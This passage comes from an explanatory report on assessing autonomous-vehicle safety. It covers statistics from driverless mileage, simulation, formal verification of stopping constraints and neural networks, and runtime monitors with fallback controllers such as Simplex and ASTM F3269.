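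Past driving can also supply part of the prior when a vehicle moves to a new setting. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example where adverse conditions make up 14% of situations in the old setting and 9% in the new one. It assumes initial confidence of 80% that the failure rate is low and 90% that the new setting is no worse than the old. On these assumptions, 1,000 old scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 new ones, even though the new setting is easier.

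### Simulating rare events

A simulator can produce dangerous situations far more often than real roads do. In realistic simulated traffic, a pedestrian might step out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 miles. Engineers can raise this to once in 100 miles and count each resulting crash as one thousandth of a crash. The estimated crash rate is still correct on average, and the computer no longer spends most of its time simulating uneventful driving. This method, called rare-event simulation, depends on knowing how often the rare events happen on real roads. If pedestrians step out twice as often as the engineers assumed, the estimated rate of these crashes will be half the true rate.

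*TeraSim* (2025) reports a simulated traffic test of the planning software in Autoware, an open-source driving system. In about 6,000 runs totaling 936 hours, the researchers estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the rate they used for human drivers. The simulation exposed a poor planner quickly, but measuring the crash rate of a planner as good as a human driver would take much longer because crashes would be far rarer. The researchers also gave the planner perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by detection errors, such as a missed pedestrian.

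Another approach is to replay real crashes. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results bear directly on deaths, but the sample contains only situations in which people crashed, so it cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make. Both kinds of simulation also depend on how closely the simulator resembles the real world.

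### Counting crashes instead of deaths

Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes rather than deaths in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers in reply to the RAND report. His reason was that seat belts and airbags will continue to prevent deaths in driverless cars. He read from RAND's graph that a million miles would be enough to show a crash rate no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars could cover that distance in a year by driving 10,000 miles each.

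The proposal works only if the ratio of crashes to deaths is similar for human drivers and machines. In the 2013 figures, human drivers had about 174 reported crashes for every death. A driverless vehicle might have a tenth as many crashes, mostly because it never bumps the car in front, but if each remaining crash were ten times as likely to kill someone, it would cause as many deaths. Injury crashes are a better substitute for deaths than minor collisions are, and serious-injury crashes are better still, but more severe crashes are rarer, so there are fewer to count.

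Waymo's data give some reason to doubt that the mix of crashes stays the same. According to the company, its vehicles have 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. So far, the reduction is larger for serious injuries than for injuries in general, which is encouraging.

### Learning from a gradual release

Kalra and Paddock expected that developers might be unable to establish safety before public use, and recommended pilot studies and regulations that change with the evidence. Waymo's driverless service has grown in roughly this way, from 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020 to 20.9 million there in 2024. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 4,000 vehicles in 15 cities, far more than the 100 vehicles RAND had imagined.

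Gradual release is the only one of these approaches that produces as many real miles as the formula requires. The public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates, so someone must be willing to halt the release. Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, ended its driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its vehicles dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Waymo suspended its freeway service in May 2026 because of problems around construction sites, which its success on city streets had not ruled out.

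### The driverless record by 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. This is almost exactly the length of RAND's failure-free test, and it is enough for useful comparisons with human drivers on several kinds of crash.

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, has required operators to report crashes that involve automated driving, but not their mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage and other operators publish little or none, so researchers can calculate crash rates for Waymo but generally not for its competitors. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies, but this method cannot show whether any of them crashes more or less often than human drivers.

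Waymo has done its own analysis. The reinsurer Swiss Re also did an insurance study in collaboration with Waymo, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the results. The most independent analysis is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers support.

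| Analysis | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Average human drivers on surface streets in the same areas | 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 95% fewer with a serious injury or death |
| Swiss Re with Waymo | 25.3 million | Insurance claims against human drivers in general, and against those in recent cars | 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, 90% fewer than those in recent cars |
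| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | Human drivers in the same urban areas, without freeways | 68% fewer crashes worth reporting to the police, 81% fewer with an injury or death |

Until June 2025, companies had to report even scratches to the regulator, whereas people often do not report crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human injury figures to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports. Teoh and colleagues instead read the accounts of 736 incidents from all companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 159, of which 64 involved Waymo vehicles with no driver. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective, but they included doubtful cases, which raises Waymo's crash rate. The driverless Waymo vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

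A comparison can also go wrong if it mixes counts of crashes with counts of crashed vehicles. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi fleet counts its own crashed vehicles, so the second figure is the fair comparison. Using the first would make the robotaxis look worse than they are.

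Other differences favour the robotaxis. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the insurers' sample, 31 were empty, so there was nobody inside to injure. This cannot explain the whole reduction, because crashes without injuries also fell. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a vehicle that beats it may still be worse than a sober, attentive person. Waymo adjusts for where its vehicles drive within each city, but not for the time of day, and none of its cities has much snow. Waymo also combines the miles of many software releases, so its average may not describe the version now on the road.

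Even so, the results have been fairly stable. Waymo's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles and 82% fewer after nearly 40 times that distance, despite some changes in method. Outside researchers used different criteria for which crashes to count and also found a large reduction, but they relied on Waymo for the mileage and the crash reports.

The smaller study included too few of the rarer crashes to distinguish a real difference from chance. Teoh and colleagues counted three crashes with cyclists, which is compatible with anything from about 0.4 to 3.7 times the human rate. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but Waymo had only two crashes there. Waymo has since driven more miles and now reports 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected from its human benchmark, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with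 93 expected. There is now also enough data to compare serious-injury crashes, of which Waymo had about 3, compared with about 58 expected.

Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately with those in human driving, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in Waymo's 50 million miles, but at the human rate in the same areas, the expected number of fatal crashes was only about one. An average human-driven fleet would therefore have had a one-in-three chance of having none. For 271 million miles, the expected number is about six, before any adjustment for the streets Waymo uses.

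*Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports that a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle in September 2025, fell into the road and died after being hit by another car, which drove off. Waymo's vehicle may not have been at fault, but the statistics for human drivers also include vehicles regardless of fault, so the assessor cannot leave this crash out. With one death, the test against RAND's 2013 benchmark would need about 435 million miles instead of 275 million. Waymo reported earlier in 2026 that it was driving just over 4 million miles a week. At 4 million a week, its total would reach 435 million in less than a year, but the 11 billion miles needed to demonstrate a 20% reduction in deaths would take more than 50 years.

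## How is a safety constraint proved before deployment?

Road testing is poor at finding rare failures because each mile covers only one set of circumstances. A proof covers every case that a mathematical model allows. A few lines of algebra show that the example vehicle can stop within its sensing range at any speed up to 20 metres per second (72 km/h). This result depends on a dry road and several other assumptions, which the assessor has to check separately.

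### From a hazard to a formal property

The work starts with a hazard, a situation that could hurt someone. Here the hazard is that the vehicle hits an obstacle in its lane. The matching safety constraint is the stopping claim, which engineers write as a formal property, in symbols that a person or a program can check:

always: v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ R

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time, a the deceleration under braking and R the sensing range. "Always" means in every state the vehicle can reach.

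The left side is the stopping distance. During the reaction time the vehicle covers v·t at full speed. It then needs v/a seconds to brake to a standstill, at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). At 20 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², the stopping distance is

20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 m

The sensing range is 100 m, which leaves a margin of 56.7 m. The stopping distance grows with speed and reaction time and shrinks with stronger braking, so this calculation also covers every lower speed, shorter reaction time and stronger braking. With the same brakes and reaction time, the property would hold at speeds up to just under 31.8 m/s.

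The claim that the vehicle will actually stop in time rests on these assumptions:

- **Speed.** The vehicle never exceeds 20 m/s, and it measures its speed correctly.
- **Detection.** The sensors detect every obstacle in the lane at 100 m or more. No bend, hilltop or parked van blocks the view.
- **Reaction time.** The 0.5 s includes processing the image, deciding to brake and building up pressure in the brakes.
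- **Decision.** The software requests full braking early enough. The formula shows only that stopping is possible. After detecting an obstacle at 100 m, the vehicle can continue at 20 m/s for at most 2.8 s before it has to react.
- **Braking.** The deceleration is at least 6 m/s² until the vehicle stops. This requires a dry, level road, sound brakes and tyres, and a load no heavier than in the brake tests.
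- **Obstacle.** The obstacle stays still. The vehicle needs 3.8 s to stop, and an oncoming car that kept driving at 20 m/s would cover 76.7 m in that time. The two would need 120 m between them and have only 100 m.

A wet road would violate the braking assumption, and spray might shorten the sensing range at the same time. Even on a dry road, the assessor cannot use algebra to prove that the software will command braking, and needs other methods to show this.

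### Model checking the decisions

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, describe a way to check the decisions of an autonomous system in which a program called a rational agent makes the high-level choices and ordinary control software carries them out. The agent stores goals, plans and "beliefs", which are statements about itself and its surroundings that may be incomplete or wrong. For example, a vehicle's agent might have a plan to request full braking whenever its beliefs include "obstacle within 50 metres".

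The check has five steps:

1. Engineers describe the agent and list every perception it can receive. These are mostly yes-or-no alerts, because control software has already compared the sensor readings with a threshold.
2. They write the property in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Fisher, Dennis and Webster also use terms for what the agent believes and intends.
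3. A model checker, a program that explores all possible executions, runs the agent. Wherever a perception might arrive, the checker follows one branch in which it does and another in which it does not.
4. The checker either confirms the property on every branch or returns an execution that violates it.
5. Engineers combine this result with separate evidence about the sensors, the controls and the surroundings.

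This check places no restrictions on the environment, so perceptions may arrive in any combination, including physically impossible ones. The result therefore does not depend on a model of traffic or weather. But the number of branches grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no perceptions give 1,024 combinations at each step and more than a billion sequences over three steps. A checker can skip states it has already explored, but checking a complicated agent may still require more memory than is available.

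In one example, a robot searches for survivors after an earthquake. The checker confirmed that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. The robot may still be wrong, for instance if rubble hides a survivor from its sensors. If engineers assume that the sensors detect every survivor and that the motors work, they can prove that the robot finds the person or the area really is empty. A robot that never leaves also satisfies the original property, so the assessor should also ask for proof that the search eventually ends.

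A failed proof can also reveal a bug. Fisher, Dennis and Webster tried to prove that a satellite knocked off its path by a leaking fuel line would eventually return to it. The checker found executions in which a request to move elsewhere arrived during the recovery, and the satellite tried to go to two places at once. An ordinary test would have found this bug only if someone had thought to send the request at that moment.

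Fisher, Dennis and Webster translated three of the British Rules of the Air into logic and verified an agent for a pilotless aircraft against them. One rule requires an aircraft to turn right if it meets another head-on and there is a danger of collision. Another requires it to make its turns to the left near an aerodrome unless instructed otherwise. They note that such work can expose inconsistencies in the rules themselves. Read literally, their formulas for these two rules conflict if an aircraft is already turning near an aerodrome when another approaches head-on, because one requires a right turn and the other forbids it.

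The guarantee covers the agent's choices but not their effects in the world. Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend this limit because nobody can build a perfect model of the world, and because we judge people similarly, by whether they made the safest choice they could with the information they had. Aircraft certification usually assumes that a pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, whereas an assessor can examine an agent's choices in detail. This is an advantage, but a vehicle with false beliefs can still hit a pedestrian. Fisher, Dennis and Webster therefore call for a second analysis of how accurate the beliefs are. They leave that analysis to other work, along with agents that learn or make new plans.

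### Proving limits on a neural network

A neural network has no stored beliefs or plans for a model checker to explore, but if its weights are frozen, an assessor can try to prove that every input within certain bounds produces an output within certain bounds. The verification program takes the network, a range for each input and a condition on the output. It returns either a proof that the condition holds or an input that violates it, unless it runs out of time.

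A toy network shows how this works. It has one input x between 0 and 1, calculates h = max(0, 2x − 1), and outputs y = h − x. The function max(0, ·), known as a ReLU, is a common building block of neural networks. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 0.2.

1. The program first calculates bounds. Since 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, h lies between 0 and 1, and y therefore lies between −1 and 1. This does not prove the property, because it allows for h = 1 and x = 0 together, which cannot happen.
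2. The program then splits the problem at the ReLU. If 2x − 1 is negative, h is 0 and y is −x, which is at most 0. Otherwise h is 2x − 1 and y is x − 1, which is also at most 0.
3. The property holds in both cases, so the proof is complete.

Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could in principle require 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as a limit on the method. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to avoid most of these cases. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier programs could. As *DeepSafe* (2017) explains, Reluplex solves the linear parts of the problem first and deals with the ReLUs only as needed, so it can often ignore many of them.

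The researchers tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype used 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons. Each network takes five numbers describing the encounter and scores five possible pieces of advice about turning, and the system chooses the advice with the lowest score. A property might require that the system never advises flying straight on when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. Such a property covers every combination of positions and speeds in the stated ranges, which no set of test flights could do.

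The ACAS Xu networks are still a standard test for verification programs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how the annual competition uses them. There are ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each. Across all its benchmarks, the competition set 3,618 problems on 553 networks, some of them far larger than those of ACAS Xu:

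| Benchmark | Adjustable numbers in the network | Inputs | What the proof has to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of values that describe an encounter between aircraft |
| Vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Small images in which each colour value may change by 1/255 of its full range |
| MetaRoom, for indoor robots | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | Tiny camera movements, for example 0.01 mm |
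| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | About 150,000 | Photographs in which between one pixel and all of them may change |

The programs attempted these problems but did not necessarily solve them. The people who propose benchmarks also tend to remove problems that are too easy, so the competition does not measure what share of a developer's safety questions a program could answer.

For one of the benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with methods that make proofs easier. He checked 10,000 images per network with α,β-CROWN, the program that also won the 2026 competition. On one set of small pictures, the better of two networks classified 84% of the images correctly. For 66%, the program could prove that the answer stayed correct if every colour value changed by up to 2/255. Kaulen trained other networks to withstand changes of up to 8/255. The best of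 these classified 57% of the images correctly, and the program could prove the answer for no more than 35%. About 5% of all the checks timed out after 1,000 seconds.

For a pedestrian detector, such a proof would cover slight variations of one photograph, but not the same pedestrian under an umbrella, because the umbrella changes many pixels by a large amount. ACAS Xu is easier because five numbers describe the whole encounter and engineers can state the dangerous ranges directly. A smaller difficulty is that many proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the installed network rounds its results, so an output very close to the limit may end up on the wrong side of it.

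### Following the controller and the vehicle together

A correct command at one moment does not guarantee a safe journey, because each command changes the vehicle's position and speed, which affect the next command. Reachability analysis follows this loop and calculates every state the vehicle could reach.

The analyst supplies a model of the vehicle's motion, the controller, a set of starting states, limits on disturbances and a set of unsafe states. The program then works as follows:

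1. It calculates the range of commands the controller could give in any of the starting states. If the controller is a neural network, this is the kind of problem in the previous section.
2. It applies those commands to the model of motion and encloses all the states that the vehicle could reach after a short time step.
3. It checks whether the enclosure overlaps the unsafe states.
4. It repeats the process from the new enclosure until the end of the chosen period.

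Suppose the example vehicle detects a stationary obstacle at 100 m and begins to react immediately. Its speed is between 19 and 20 m/s, its reaction time between 0.3 and 0.5 s, and its deceleration between 6 and 7 m/s². After one second it has travelled between 17.3 and 19.3 m, and its speed is between 14.1 and 17 m/s. Continuing in this way, the program calculates that the vehicle stops after between 31.5 and 43.3 m, so every reachable position is more than 56 m from the obstacle.

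This case is simple because the fastest start, slowest reaction and weakest braking are the worst combination at every moment. With steering or a neural network, the worst case may lie somewhere in the middle of the ranges. The program therefore encloses the reachable states in a simpler shape, which usually includes some states that the vehicle cannot reach. If the shape contains no unsafe states, the vehicle is safe in the model. If it contains some, the vehicle may be able to reach them, or they may all be among the extra states. The excess can also compound. If each step made the shape 5% wider than necessary, it would be about 131 times as wide as necessary after 100 steps.

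Ladner and colleagues' report describes two tools that can analyse such loops, CORA and NNV. CORA's developers give the example of a neural network that controls a car and has to keep a safe distance for a certain period. Researchers have also applied reachability analysis to traffic without a neural network in the loop. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists a study in which a wrong-way driver threatens two autonomous vehicles on a three-lane road.

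The result normally covers only the chosen period, so an analysis of ten seconds does not exclude a crash in the eleventh. To remove the time limit, analysts can look for a set of safe states that the vehicle never leaves once it is inside. One VNN-COMP benchmark, cersyve, tests whether programs can prove this for nine control tasks, but each task has only two to six state variables. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) report in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that existing methods can prove the safety of systems with a few simple sensor readings but become intractable when the input comes from a camera.

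### Joining proofs of separate components

Since no single method can handle the whole vehicle, engineers divide it into components and prove something about each. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they prove that one component behaves safely if an assumption about the rest of the system holds. They then have to show that the rest of the system satisfies the assumption, which they call discharging it. Păsăreanu and colleagues give the simplest form of the rule:

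1. If assumption A holds, component M₁ guarantees property P.
2. Component M₂ satisfies A under all conditions.
3. Therefore M₁ and M₂ together guarantee P.

For the vehicle, P could be that it stops before reaching a stationary obstacle. M₁ is the decision software, the brakes and the vehicle's motion, and M₂ is the camera and the pedestrian detector. A is that M₂ reports every obstacle before it is closer than 43.3 m. The stopping-distance calculation and the model check provide the first line of the argument. The second line requires a proof about the camera and the detector, and the conclusion does not follow without it.

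Mistakes can also arise where the components meet. The detector team might read the 0.5 s reaction time as its own allowance, while the brake team reads it as the time for pressure to build up. Each team could prove that its part takes no more than 0.5 s, but together the parts could take 1 s, which would make the stopping distance 53.3 m. The assessor should therefore compare the wording and units of each assumption with those of the guarantee meant to discharge it.

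Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, divided a simulated Mars rover in a similar way. One tool showed that whenever the rover sets off for a waypoint, it eventually believes that it has arrived. A second showed that it takes no action until its wheels, arm and mast are ready, and that it is never at a certain waypoint while the radiation there is too high. A third checked, for example, that each command sent to the arm eventually receives a reply. The second proof depended on assumptions about wind and radiation, so the team added software that checks those assumptions while the rover runs. They left linking the separate results in one framework to future work, so they did not prove that the mission as a whole is safe.

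### When nobody can prove an assumption about perception

The assumption that a detector reports every obstacle in time is very hard to prove. A proof would have to cover the network, the camera and everything that can affect an image, such as low sun, dirt or fog. Researchers have tried several ways around this.

In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a neural network replaces the camera by generating small images of a road with a vehicle at a given distance. Its inputs are the distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image. Verification programs try to prove that the estimate stays close to the true distance for a range of inputs. Using the generator reduces the input from thousands of pixels to five numbers, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it excludes fog, for example, if the generator never draws it.

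Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated which perception errors the rest of an autonomous system could tolerate. Their example was TaxiNet, a neural network that uses camera images of a taxiway to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

1. They modelled the controller and the aircraft's motion with three bands of position and three of heading. The controller could steer left, steer right or go straight.
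2. They checked that the aircraft was safe if the estimates were always correct. This ruled out mistakes in the controller itself.
3. They then allowed the network to report anything, and an algorithm worked backwards from the unsafe states to find every sequence of reports that could lead there.
4. The remaining sequences formed the weakest sufficient assumption, which rules out only the reports that could make the aircraft unsafe.

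The resulting assumption is less strict than requiring correct estimates. If the aircraft is far to the right and heading further right, only one of the nine possible reports is accurate, but three are safe because they all make the controller steer left. Developers can use such assumptions to test or train the network. In the simplest version, the model of the controller and aircraft had 99 states and the assumption had 7. With 101 bands of position, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and a laptop calculated the assumption in 82 seconds.

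Păsăreanu and colleagues say that proving the assumption for the real camera and network is infeasible, and suggest checking it during operation instead. They also estimated how often the assumption would fail, using the network's performance on 11,108 images. When the aircraft was in the left-hand band, the network placed it in the centre 68% of the time. The probability that the assumption would fail at some point approached 1 over longer periods, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. A system that stops whenever the assumption fails would be safe in the model, but it might stop too often to be useful.

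If perception errors are unavoidable, an assessor can estimate how likely they are to cause an accident. The assessor first runs the network on labelled images and counts how often it gives each answer in each true state. These frequencies then replace the camera and the network in the model. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM adds up the probabilities of all sequences that end in an unsafe state.

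The answer depends on how the images are grouped. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. The researchers calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centre line during two periods of 20 steps each. They assumed at least a 90% chance that it started on the line and pointed along it, and took the worst case that fitted this condition:

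| Light in the two periods | Probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Both kinds of image pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled risk figure is about ten times too high for good light and far too low for the dark. An assessor who saw only that figure might reject the system altogether, although restricting it to good light would remove most of the risk.

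Watson and colleagues also give a rule for longer journeys when nobody knows the order of the conditions. Suppose that a certain requirement on the aircraft's likely position holds at the start of each period and, if nothing has gone wrong, again at the end. If the probability of an error in any one period is then at most ε, the probability over k periods is at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k

If ε is 3%, the limit for ten periods is 26%. The true probability may be lower, because the rule treats every period as if it were the worst.

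These calculations assume that each new error is independent of earlier ones, once the aircraft's state and the light are known, which can make them far too optimistic. Suppose the example vehicle's detector takes ten images a second and misses a pedestrian in 10% of single images. It takes 28 images between 100 m and 43.3 m. If the errors were independent, the probability of missing the pedestrian in all 28 would be 10⁻²⁸. But if the detector fails because of the pedestrian's umbrella, it will probably fail in every image. The assessor therefore needs data on whole encounters as well as on single images.

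Bensalem and colleagues doubt that learned models can become as reliable as ordinary software, and they favour statistical guarantees for learning components in general. They would first search a network for failures, use formal proof only once the searches stopped finding any, and then estimate the remaining risk from data.

### Checking the model, the property and the assumptions

A proof covers the model, the property and the assumptions that went into it, and an assessor must check all three. To check the model, the assessor compares it with the real machine. The stopping-distance formula assumes that full braking begins at a single instant, but real brake pressure builds up gradually. Track measurements can show whether 0.5 s is long enough to allow for this buildup. In the simplest TaxiNet model, the aircraft moves across the taxiway one whole band at a time, so the proof applies to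 a real aircraft only if someone shows that this simplification is harmless.

Each assumption needs its own evidence and a person responsible for it. For the example vehicle, a code review can confirm the speed limit, and brake tests with worn tyres and a full load can support the figure of 6 m/s². The detection assumption probably needs track tests, road data and checks during operation. A proof is incomplete if it depends on an assumption that nobody has tested, proved or arranged to monitor.

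The assessor should ask who wrote the property and whether it captures the hazard. In the TaxiNet study, the industry partner based the limits of 8 m and 35 degrees on the dimensions of the taxiway. These limits may be reasonable, but an aircraft could stay within both and still hit a badly parked truck with its wing. Developers also have an incentive, perhaps without noticing it, to choose properties that their systems satisfy. An assessor can reduce this risk by listing the hazards independently before reading the developer's constraints.

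The stopping constraint has a gap of this kind, because it does not account for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. If the van is 20 m ahead when the pedestrian steps out, a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s covers 10 m before it begins to brake and hits the pedestrian at 16.7 m/s (60 km/h). The formal property still holds, because the stopping distance is less than the sensing range of 100 m. A better constraint would keep the stopping distance below the distance to the nearest place where a person could be hidden. The vehicle would then have to slow to 12.8 m/s (46 km/h) by the time it was 20 m from the van, and slow further as it came closer. On a street lined with parked cars it would have to drive very slowly, so the developer, the regulator and the public would need to agree on how much of this risk to accept.

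## How is a constraint checked during operation?

The proof that the example vehicle can stop in time holds only while its assumptions are true, and nobody can guarantee in advance that the roads will be dry and the cameras clean. Developers therefore add a runtime monitor, a separate, simpler component that checks the constraint or its assumptions while the vehicle drives. If the check fails, the monitor triggers a fallback, such as braking to a stop.

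### Why a monitor is easier to verify

A monitor for the stopping constraint calculates the stopping distance from speed, reaction time and deceleration, and compares it with the distance available. Unlike the learned software that plans the vehicle's path, it needs only these four values. An assessor can read all of its code and prove that it gives the right answer for every permitted input.

The monitor also has an easier task than the planner, because it only has to detect that the vehicle is about to run out of room, not find a good way through traffic. If the monitor and the fallback both work, the vehicle keeps to the constraint whatever the planner commands.

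This advantage disappears if the monitor depends on the learning component for its inputs. If the detector misses a pedestrian, a monitor that gets its distances from the detector will miss the pedestrian too. A laser scanner that reports any solid object in the lane, without classifying it, would be a better source, although heavy rain can affect it too.

### The Simplex arrangement

The standard way to combine these parts is called Simplex. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper on upgrading control software safely. Lui Sha applied the idea to aircraft in 2001 and described it as using simplicity to control complexity. The arrangement has four parts:

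- **Complex controller.** It does the job well, but nobody can fully verify it. In the example vehicle, this is the learned planner.
- **Fallback controller.** It does less, but engineers have verified it. Here it brakes as hard as possible and stays in the lane.
- **Monitor.** It compares the state of the vehicle with a limit.
- **Switching rule.** It determines which controller's commands reach the brakes and steering.

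The vehicle repeats the following steps many times a second:

1. The complex controller issues a command, such as "continue at 20 m/s".
2. The monitor calculates where the vehicle could be at the next check if it obeyed.
3. The monitor tests whether the fallback could still prevent a collision from there.
4. If it could, the switch passes on the complex controller's command. Otherwise the fallback takes over.
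5. The complex controller regains control only when the vehicle is well inside the limit. Without this margin, control could flip back and forth several times a second, which engineers call chattering.

A state is recoverable if the fallback can keep the vehicle safe from then on. The vehicle starts in a recoverable state. The switching rule permits a command only if the next state is also recoverable, and the fallback keeps the vehicle in recoverable states. The vehicle therefore always remains in a recoverable state. This safety argument does not depend on how the complex controller works, but it requires a sound fallback, correct measurements and an accurate model of the vehicle's motion.

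### Switching while the fallback can still succeed

A monitor that waited for a collision would be useless, and one that reacts slightly late is not much better. At 20 m/s on a dry road, the example vehicle needs 43.3 m to stop. Suppose the monitor triggers the brakes when a stationary obstacle is 40 m away. The vehicle covers 10 m during the reaction time and brakes over the remaining 30 m, so it hits the obstacle at

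√(20² − 2 × 6 × 30) = 6.3 m/s

or about 23 km/h. The fallback has worked exactly as designed, but it started 3.3 m too late.

The threshold also has to allow for the time between checks. If the monitor runs ten times a second, the vehicle can travel 2 m before the next check, which raises the threshold to 45.3 m. If the measured distance can be up to 5% too long, the threshold rises to 47.6 m. Each allowance makes the monitor safer but more likely to interrupt a planner that was about to brake anyway.

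### ASTM F3269 in aviation

In aviation, this arrangement is called run-time assurance. ASTM International, a standards organisation, published a standard for it on unmanned aircraft, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. NASA says the standard grew out of its own work on small drones between 2015 and 2017, which combined ground-collision avoidance, a virtual fence and a system for forced landings.

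ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021) calls the complex controller a "complex function", meaning any part that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance. This could be a neural network, or an ordinary car component whose maker will not release its source code. The standard calls the fallback a "recovery function" and adds an input manager, which checks sensor data before the monitor uses them.

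The standard separates the limit that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. The 2017 edition explained how to calculate the gap between them. Engineers add up the time needed to process sensor data, reach a decision, begin the recovery and complete it, and may then add a safety buffer.

Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to write the second edition, describe two further rules from its draft. The first is that, at every operating point where the complex function may run, a monitor must be able to detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. For example, if a drone's monitor works at up to 30 m/s but its recovery manoeuvre works only up to 25 m/s, the drone may not fly faster than 25 m/s until engineers improve the manoeuvre. The second is that the monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the assurance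 level that the complex function would otherwise have needed, so a developer cannot avoid the cost of certifying to that level by adding a cheap monitor.

One of the standard's own examples is a ground-collision avoidance system. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map, then rolls the wings level and pulls up shortly before it would be too late for an automatic recovery to clear the ground. The US Air Force began fitting one to its F-16 fighters in 2014 and credits it with saving several pilots, including some who had lost consciousness in hard turns. In this case, the pilot is the "complex function". The rescues show that a late automatic recovery can work in real emergencies, but not how often the system misses a danger or raises a false alarm. The system also relies on a stored map, which can include fixed terrain such as mountains but not moving obstacles such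 as pedestrians.

In a German Aerospace Center study of low-flying cargo drones, a monitor ends the flight if the drone crosses a virtual fence, so that the drone does not continue over a populated area. The fence must therefore be far enough from the nearest houses for the drone to come down before it reaches them.

An aircraft with several monitors may receive conflicting instructions, such as one from a terrain monitor to climb and one from a traffic monitor to descend. F3269 requires the monitors together to select one action, but leaves the method to the designer. NASA's drone project gave human life the highest priority, followed by the aircraft and then its mission.

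Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies F3269 to learning components. The company accepts that such a component may still behave unexpectedly, but argues that the surrounding architecture prevents this from affecting safety. This holds only for dangers that a monitor can detect and a fallback can handle. An altitude monitor, for example, would not detect that a drone had chosen the wrong landing site.

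### A speed limit for rain

A monitor can also act before any obstacle appears, by limiting the vehicle's speed. Suppose rain halves the example vehicle's braking to 3 m/s² and cuts its sensing range to 60 m. At 20 m/s, the stopping distance becomes

20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 3) = 10 + 66.7 = 76.7 m

which is 16.7 m more than the vehicle can see. To find a safe speed, the monitor solves the stopping constraint for v:

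v ≤ √(a²t² + 2aR) − a·t

With a = 3 m/s², t = 0.5 s and R = 60 m, this gives

v ≤ √(2.25 + 360) − 1.5 = 17.5 m/s

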